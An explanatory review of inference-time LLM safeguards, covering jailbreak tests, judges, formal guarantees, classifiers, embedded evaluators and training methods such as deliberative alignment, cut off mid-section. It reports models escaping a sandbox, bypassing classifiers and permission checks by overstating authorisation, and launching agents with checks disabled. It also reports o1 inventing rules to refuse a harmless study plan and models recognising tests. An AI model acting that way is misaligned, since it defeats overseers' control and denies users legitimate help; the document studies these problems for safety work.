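# Inference-time safety mechanisms for large language models and whether they can offer guarantees

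## How a model produces an answer and what a safety guarantee would say

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights. Inference is the process of running these same weights on each new prompt to produce an answer. An inference-time safety mechanism is any measure that acts during this process, such as a filter on prompts, a change to the words the model can pick, a program that compares several draft answers, or extra time for the model to reason.

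Such measures matter most for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through a product or a programming interface, so they cannot remove its safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its filters, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER*. Developers test their safeguards heavily, but whether anyone can also prove something about them depends a great deal on what the proof is supposed to cover.

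The example used throughout is a member of the public asking a publicly available assistant how to make a certain poisonous gas at home. Declining or warning about accidents would be harmless, but giving instructions that work would be harmful.

### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure as a loop:

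1. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
3. It adds the token to the text.
4. If the token is the special end marker, the answer is complete. Otherwise the loop starts again.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens, each computed from everything before it:

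$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}P(y_\ell\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software turns scores into probabilities with a formula that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write as

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

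If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one comes up 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. The formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Many systems then cut off the least likely tokens, which does produce zeros, but Nazeri and colleagues still describe the chance of a harmful answer from a well-trained model as "rarely exactly zero". In the gas example, the assistant may open with a refusal nearly every time, but on the rare draw where it opens with "Sure", every later token depends on that opening.

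The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the main cause to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round, the order can change the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the answers diverge from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these effects barely change token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8. Google acknowledges the problem in its documentation, which describes its outputs as mostly deterministic,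 according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025).

This affects proofs because some methods compute a guarantee from token probabilities, and on a live service those probabilities drift slightly from one request to the next. Outsiders often cannot read them at all. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned any token probabilities on request.

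### Where a safeguard can act

Training changes a model's weights, and so its default behaviour everywhere, while inference-time measures leave the weights unchanged and act on a particular exchange. The survey *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers need both. Training is hard to revise after release, and no training run can anticipate every later policy, local law or new jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the safeguards). Building safety into a model through training can also significantly degrade its abilities, as Wadhwa and colleagues note. A developer can replace a filter without retraining the model. But filters alone are brittle, because attackers can adapt to a fixed detector and get around it, and then only the model's own training can stop it from giving harmful instructions.

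Safety mechanisms can act as early as the prompt. A guard classifier, a separate model that screens text, can stop the gas question before the assistant starts answering, or the developer can add instructions to the prompt. During generation, software can lower the probability of certain tokens, alter the model's internal activations, or check the partial answer and halt it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that checks the partial answer and raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a threshold. A check on the finished answer can use the whole text, but the user has to wait for it. At that stage the system can also generate several answers and choose among them, or abstain, meaning it returns none.

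Assistants increasingly act as well as write, so a safeguard can also intervene at the tool call, which triggers an action in other software. An assistant that orders ingredients for the gas may do harm without writing anything objectionable. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard that screens each action of a phone-operating agent before it runs, and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies separate thresholds to the different fields of a tool call.

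A system can respond to an alarm without refusing the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that re-routes a flagged request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability that could be misused. An earlier Anthropic safeguards plan pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline.

### The judge

A judge has to decide which answers count as harmful. Let $J(x,y)=1$ if the judge labels answer $y$ to prompt $x$ harmful, and $J(x,y)=0$ otherwise. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. These judges can disagree badly. For example, a word list containing the name of the gas would flag a good safety warning, and a judge that only searches for refusal phrases would pass an apology followed by the full instructions.

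Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its attack success rate, the share of requests for which the judge labels an answer harmful, was 96.0% with a judge that checks whether refusal phrases are missing and 2.7% with a language model that grades how specific and convincing the answer is. The rates differ partly because many answers only translated the request back into English, as 31 of 50 reviewed answers from one model did.

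The more sophisticated judges can also be unreliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones, while three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding one refusal sentence before an unchanged harmful answer flipped those models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time.

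Proofs have the same difficulty because harmfulness has no complete formal definition. As Wadhwa and colleagues put it, every evaluation therefore fixes some test that a computer can carry out, and the guarantee holds relative to that test. Suppose someone proves that the assistant gives an answer the judge labels harmful at most once in 1,000 tries. If the judge catches only 6% of harmful answers, the true rate could be about one in 60 even though the theorem is correct.

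### Why a good test result is not a guarantee

Developers commonly test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, observe that this can rule out the attacks that were tried but gives no information about other possible attacks.

Even without an attack, a model that gives no harmful answers when tested once per request may give some when asked repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request at an ordinary temperature, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while one researcher's informal reading found about 42%. The exact share is uncertain because the judge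 had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, but simple arithmetic predicts an increase. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p=1\%$ and 90 tries, that is about 60%.

Unlike a test, a guarantee states the range of inputs and the assumptions under which its conclusion extends to cases nobody tried. Testing can sometimes support such a guarantee. Repeated answers to one prompt are a random sample of what the model would answer, so a statistician can compute a confidence bound, a limit that is correct with a chosen probability such as 95%. But red-team attacks are not a random sample, and nobody knows the distribution of future attacks.

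### Five forms of guarantee

Write $h(x)$ for the probability that the whole system, safeguards included, gives an answer to prompt $x$ that the judge labels harmful:

$$h(x)=\Pr_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}[J(x,y)=1]$$

Suppose the assistant gives working instructions in one out of 1,000 answers to the plain question about the gas, and a jailbreak that puts the question inside a story raises this to one in two. Questions about the gas, in any wording, make up one in 10,000 of the prompts the assistant receives, and it answers all other prompts harmlessly.

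The most ambitious guarantee covers every input:

$$\forall x:\ h(x)=0$$

This guarantee means that, for every prompt anyone could send, the probability of a harmful answer is zero. The assistant already fails this standard on the plain question. A system that always declines would meet it, so the difficulty is meeting it while remaining useful. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states, disclaims any such guarantee. The guarantee would require a classifier that correctly judges safety for all possible prompts and answers, and developers have only finite data from which to train one. Allowing a small probability $\varepsilon$ instead of zero relaxes the requirement, but the condition that it hold for every prompt is harder to meet.

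A more modest version names a set $S$ of inputs:

$$\forall x\in S:\ h(x)=0$$

For every prompt in $S$, a harmful answer has probability zero. Let the developer block 500 listed wordings of the gas question, the plain one included. The guarantee then holds for those 500 with certainty, and the story version, which is not on the list, goes straight through. Everything hangs on whether $S$ resembles what people send. Kezins and colleagues chose a subtler set for guard classifiers: regions drawn around the internal representations of known toxic prompts. The property they checked was

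$$\forall z\in\mathcal{R}:\ f(z)>\tau$$

that is, for every point $z$ in the region $\mathcal{R}$, the classifier's harm score $f(z)$ exceeds its alarm threshold $\tau$. Three classifiers with good test scores all failed it when the regions were boxes. The failing points are positions in the classifier's internal space, however, and the researchers could not convert them back into prompts, so it remains open which of these gaps an attacker could reach by typing.

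The guarantee can also concern a single prompt $x_0$ and the randomness of the model's own sampling:

$$h(x_0)\le\varepsilon$$

The probability that a randomly drawn answer to this one prompt is harmful is at most $\varepsilon$. Without the blocklist, the assistant meets a limit of $\varepsilon=1\%$ on the plain question but far exceeds it on the story version. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a user who asks the plain question 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting the instructions at least once. Some proofs about steering generation are meant to establish almost-sure safety, the case $\varepsilon=0$, in which an answer is safe with probability one.

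Many statistical methods instead bound an average over a distribution $D$ of prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[h(x)]\le\alpha$$

Under an average-case guarantee, the probability of harm is at most $\alpha$, averaged over prompts drawn from $D$ and over the model's sampling. *CORA* has such a guarantee for actions. With $\alpha=0.01$, on average at most 1% of proposed actions are both harmful and carried out. This kind of guarantee offers very little protection for the gas question. If the assistant gave working instructions every time somebody asked, its average harm rate over all traffic would be one in 10,000, a hundred times below a 1% target.

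There is a further wrinkle, because developers set the filter's threshold $\lambda$ from a calibration sample of labelled cases, and that sample is itself random. The basic guarantee averages over possible samples too. Schirmer and colleagues, who apply the method chiefly to false alarms, also give a stronger version:

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\big(\mathcal{R}(\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

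Here $\mathcal{R}(\lambda)$ is the average risk at the chosen threshold. It stays within $\alpha$ for all but a share $\delta$ of the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Both versions assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. An attacker who sends only the story version changes that distribution, and the average risk becomes one half.

The last form drops absolute limits and compares a combined system with the models that went into it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, take $k$ models and prove, for a procedure that sometimes abstains,

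$$\forall x,\ \forall U:\quad q(U\mid x)\le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U\mid x)$$

For every prompt $x$ and every set $U$ of answers that someone might call unsafe, the probability $q$ that the combined system returns an answer in $U$ is at most $R$ times the average of $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(s)}$, the $s$ lowest of the $k$ models' probabilities of returning such an answer. The operator chooses $R$ and $s$. Because the bound holds for every $U$, proving it doesn't require choosing a judge to decide which answers are unsafe, but calculating it for the gas question does.

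Suppose three of five models give the instructions once in a million answers and the other two always give them. With $s=3$ and $R=10$, the combined system gives them at most once in 100,000 answers. The single assistant gives them once in 1,000 answers to the plain question, which meets the 1% limit but is 100 times the combined system's bound. If the story version works half the time on all five models, however, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect the procedure to help more against a backdoor planted in a minority of the models than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

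## How closed models are tested before and after release

Most of what anyone knows about the safety of closed models comes from tests. Developers publish their own results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. They also invite some outsiders to run further tests before release. After release, anyone with an account can test the model. How much outside testers can learn depends on which parts of the system they can see.

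### What testers can see

| What the tester sees | Who usually sees it | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers | Anyone with an account | Send harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, and count how often the system answers or refuses |
| Token probabilities | Customers of some programming interfaces | Calculate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to come up |
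| Raw reasoning text | The developer and some invited evaluators | Check whether the model noticed the test, or planned something its answer leaves out |
| Guard classifier decisions | The developer, and evaluators with special access | Work out which safeguard stopped a request and how many requests each one misses |
| Weights and internal activations | The developer, and evaluators with special access | Use the model's own mathematics to search for attacks, and look for signs of test awareness that never reach the text |

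Suppose a tester asks an assistant how to make a poisonous gas and gets a polite refusal. The model may have declined, a filter may have stopped the request, or the system may have passed it to a weaker model that declined. A tester who sees only the answers can't easily tell which of these happened.

Users can mistake a change in a model's safeguards for a change in the model itself. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that when Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a temporary withdrawal, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Knowing which model answered also matters when interpreting a successful jailbreak. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's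 own attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. Someone who saw only the answers would have blamed the stronger model, although the safeguard had partly worked by leaving the attacker with a less capable one.

The text in which a model reasons before answering shows more of how the answer came about. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning text. But a model may have some control over what it writes there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling its extended reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to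 monitor.

Developers can also test versions they don't release. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, without any safeguards, and gives some outside evaluators models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both. Comparing the versions helps show whether a model can't do a task or has been trained to refuse it. If the helpful-only version can't give working instructions for the gas, a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards matters much less.

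### A safeguards evaluation, step by step

A typical evaluation starts with requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI described one such test when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its testers took requests for forbidden content from several harm categories and inserted a known jailbreak into each, following an academic test called StrongReject. In the gas example, the plain question would be the base request and the version inside a story would be the test prompt. An automated judge then checked each of the model's answers against OpenAI's policy for the relevant harm category. The published score is the share of answers that the judge did not label unsafe, which is one minus the attack success rate.

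That score depends heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the failure rate no longer describes any natural population of jailbreaks. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 prompts, drops 600 that every model passes, and finds that one model fails 40 of the other 400. The published failure rate is 10%, while the rate on the original set is 4%, and neither figure estimates how often real attackers succeed.

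The judge also makes errors. The "instant" version of GPT-5.2, which answers without long reasoning, scored worse than its predecessor on this test. OpenAI investigated and found that some of the apparent failures were grading mistakes.

By September 2026, scores had improved in at least one area. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a nearly fivefold drop in the share it fails to refuse. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, so the result mainly reflects the model's own refusals. Classifiers also screen the traffic, some by reading the model's internal activations, and offline detection looks for abuse afterwards.

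The failure rates of the model and the classifier can be multiplied together only if attacks that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. Under that assumption, if the classifier caught 95% of attacks, about 0.4% of all attempts would succeed. But an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked will look for prompts that get past both, so the true rate under sustained attack could be far higher.

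Developers also choose which configuration to test, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows. Both names refer to the same set of weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic ran its standard tests for handling harmful requests on Mythos to see what the model does by itself. The tests include single requests, longer conversations, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which check for wrongful refusals.

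Mythos 5.1 rarely refused the harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, claude.ai, the safety instructions that the site adds to every conversation improved the model's behaviour in both single requests and longer conversations. These few paragraphs of text, added at inference time, made up for some of what training had missed. A business that builds a product on the model would have to write such instructions itself to get the same benefit.

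Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to be cautious because the model's skills in that area had grown, and it accepts that they will block some harmless or borderline work. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands, because of cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic also had internal and external testers attack the safeguards, and reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its "critical" severity class.

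Assistants that use tools need another kind of test because the attacker may not be the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an assistant may read. Anthropic tests for prompt injection separately in coding, computer use and browsing, and also brings in outside attackers. Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on one external benchmark of such attacks. Testing can also reveal unexpected problems. During external testing, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

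### Constitutional Classifiers

The most fully documented test of an inference-time safeguard is that of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025). The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the list to write many example prompts and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One screens the prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token as the guarded model writes it and can stop it partway.

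The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly any forbidden question. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because a dangerous project usually requires many answers. A person who wants to make the gas may need to know about ingredients, equipment and troubleshooting, and a trick that works for one question in ten would leave most of their questions unanswered. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it is a weaker standard than a limit on $h(x)$, the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, because a system could pass while giving harmful answers to a few of the questions.

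In its main test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype guarded by classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

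Anthropic then put a version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The two trials involved a similar number of hours but had different outcomes. This is probably partly because the public attacked a less strict system, one that had to be usable. The pool of attackers may also have mattered, since it was different and nearly twice as large, and one talented person is enough to find a jailbreak. Anyone who had read "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" as a prediction about the practical version would have been wrong within a week.

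Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had learned to split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless by itself. The new system therefore judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, the system first screens all traffic with a cheap check, which relies partly on activations the model computes anyway, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

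| | First practical version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Human attack effort | about 3,700 hours in the public challenge | about 1,700 hours |
| What attackers found | one universal jailbreak; four people passed every level | one high-risk vulnerability; no universal jailbreak |

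With the successor's lower refusal rate, a service with a million conversations a day would block about 500 of them instead of 3,800. This makes the successor much easier to leave on for everyone, which may matter as much for safety as the attack results do.

The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the successor, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. This rate is useful for comparing defences that face similar attackers, but it isn't the probability that the next attack will succeed. Many of the attempts were variations on ideas that had already failed, and someone who finds a working attack can reuse it and share it with others. The attempts are also far from a random sample, since a bounty programme is designed to attract highly atypical attackers.

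OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about its own tests. It revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers decide which of their test results to publish, and a reader can't check most of them. Outside evaluation is supposed to help, but until recently evaluators usually had a short period with a nearly finished model. METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example. METR (2026) tested the model through its API, with some additional information from Anthropic, and received no payment. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The review covered the model's ability to automate AI research, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

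Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, says that some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, so tests of the final version come too late. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

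Some evidence suggests that deeper access reveals different problems. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports on a three-week exercise in which two researchers examined how OpenAI monitored AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training, which they could not have discovered by prompting the public product.

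Both companies announced longer arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

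OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw reasoning text and selected tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access. It can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI turned down and how this affected its conclusions, and the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

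Transluce says this is not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months and can explain publicly what limited their work. But they can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

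These programmes may add less to the testing of inference-time safeguards than their names suggest. The OpenAI assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo will look at whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, METR at misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire at the models' internal workings. None of these chiefly tests whether a stranger can talk the public assistant into explaining how to make the gas. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) does include safeguard tests in its plan, but acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

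### When the system changes after the test

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. The developer of a closed model can change its weights, filters or built-in instructions at any time, and users see only the answers.

Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A jailbreak technique then led the US government to impose export controls, and the model came back on July 1 with a new classifier. Robustness results from early June therefore describe a system that users could no longer reach in July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers a single technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is very little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

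The version that evaluators test can differ from the released one. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before release, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Small differences between snapshots may not affect a broad judgement about ability, but they matter more for jailbreaks, which can depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

Safeguards can also differ between users on the same day. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies stricter treatment to accounts it considers higher risk. This is sensible, but it complicates outside testing. A researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account may soon look like a high-risk user, and would then be testing a stricter system than a new attacker would face. A researcher with a trusted account could be testing a more lenient one.

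Outsiders can detect some changes to a closed model. Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly requests a single token and applies a statistical test to its average log probability. Averaging compensates for the small random drift in live services. The method can detect a change as small as one additional training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, it works only where the interface reveals token probabilities, and it tests only the model. If a developer loosened a separate guard classifier without changing the model, the probabilities would stay the same and the test would miss the change.

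Monitoring after release can catch failures that earlier tests missed, but it can miss failures too. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. That figure includes only what the monitoring detected, so it leaves out anything a model or user successfully hid.

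### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. This is doubtful because recent models often recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic checks whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour in its automated behavioural audits, which put the model through simulated scenarios and look for misconduct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviews each transcript, and a judge then gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

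cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of what this does to the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Simple arithmetic shows why the missing estimate matters. Let $m$ be the rate of harmful behaviour in tests, and let $w$ be the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that the other tests are typical of real use, where it never suspects one. The rate in real use is then

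$$\frac{m}{1-w}$$

With $w=43\%$, real use would be about 1.75 times as harmful as the tests suggest, which most developers could allow for with a safety margin. With $w=95\%$, it would be 20 times as harmful. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse if it treats the request as a test with no real consequences.

The developers acknowledge the uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its argument, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it, and tells readers to interpret the lack of observed failures alongside such findings. Test awareness doesn't always appear in a model's text, so it helps to examine the activations, but only people with access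 to them can do that.

Guard classifiers are less prone than the main model to behaving differently in tests. A classifier that reads only text gives the same text the same score whether it comes from a tester or a customer, so its measured error rates can mislead only if the test prompts are unlike real ones. The first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers is a possible exception because it reads the main model's activations, which may differ when a prompt looks like a test.

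## Experiments on reinforcement learning, decoding changes and steering

Tests of a deployed assistant usually measure all its safeguards together. In an experiment, researchers can change one safeguard, keep everything else the same, and count the harmful answers before and after. Most of these experiments use small open-weight models because the work usually requires access to a model's internals. OpenAI has also published experiments on its closed models.

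Some of these safeguards begin in training, which can teach the model to follow a procedure each time it answers, such as checking the request against a set of rules.

### Reasoning about written rules

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a grader gives the answer a numerical score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The model that writes the answers is not given the rules those people applied, so it has to learn them from the scores.

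OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces many jailbreaks and wrongful refusals to this indirect teaching, and to the fact that earlier models had to answer immediately. OpenAI's alternative, which it used for its o1 model, has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant written policy in front of each safety-related prompt, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A grader that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
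3. It deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers. The model therefore has to learn to recall the policy from memory.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, with the same policy-reading grader supplying the reward.

Nobody has to write or label answers by hand. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes a request for help avoiding the police in a simple letter code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies the trick, refers to the policy on wrongdoing and refuses.

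In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) compares the model with the earlier GPT-4o. On a difficult set of forbidden requests, 92% of o1's answers contained no unsafe content, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. o1 didn't become safer simply by refusing more, because it also answered 94% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, while GPT-4o answered 92.4%. But the comparison can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training, and longer reasoning may itself be a defence.

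A model that recalls rules from memory can also invent them. OpenAI's monitor flagged 91 of about 100,000 answers to synthetic prompts as cases where the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be cheating.

OpenAI tested o1 on known jailbreaks, including some from ChatGPT traffic and academic work. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that people had essentially designed these attacks against models that don't reason about policies. The results therefore don't show how o1 would fare against an adaptive attacker, who would target the reasoning. The commentary also objects that the method makes a model better at applying a rulebook but does little about a model whose aims conflict with the rulebook's purpose.

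The original model's behaviour can survive this training too. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning models as teachers to train smaller open-weight models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) in much the same way. When they drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. After an unsafe answer, the trained model's internal state tended to be closer to the original model's.

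This suggested returning whichever of the eight answers had the internal state least like the original model's. On average, the rule reduced attack success by 28% to 35%, depending on the test set, and by 22% to 48% in models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Choosing the answer the model was most certain of raised attack success by 46% to 87%.

Pathmanathan and Huang report that the gains persist against adaptive attacks. They describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a general-knowledge test with the setting that gave the 28% to 35% reductions. The system also has to write eight answers for every one it returns. The same guard classifier filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final answers, so its blind spots could affect all three.

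### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained o3, a successor to o1, to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this fails when the user's purpose is unclear. They asked o3 for technical details about igniting a firework compound. It answered in full when they worded the request like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information a little more bluntly.

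Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, grades what the answer contains. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general information, and declining with an explanation and safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

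$$r=h\cdot s$$

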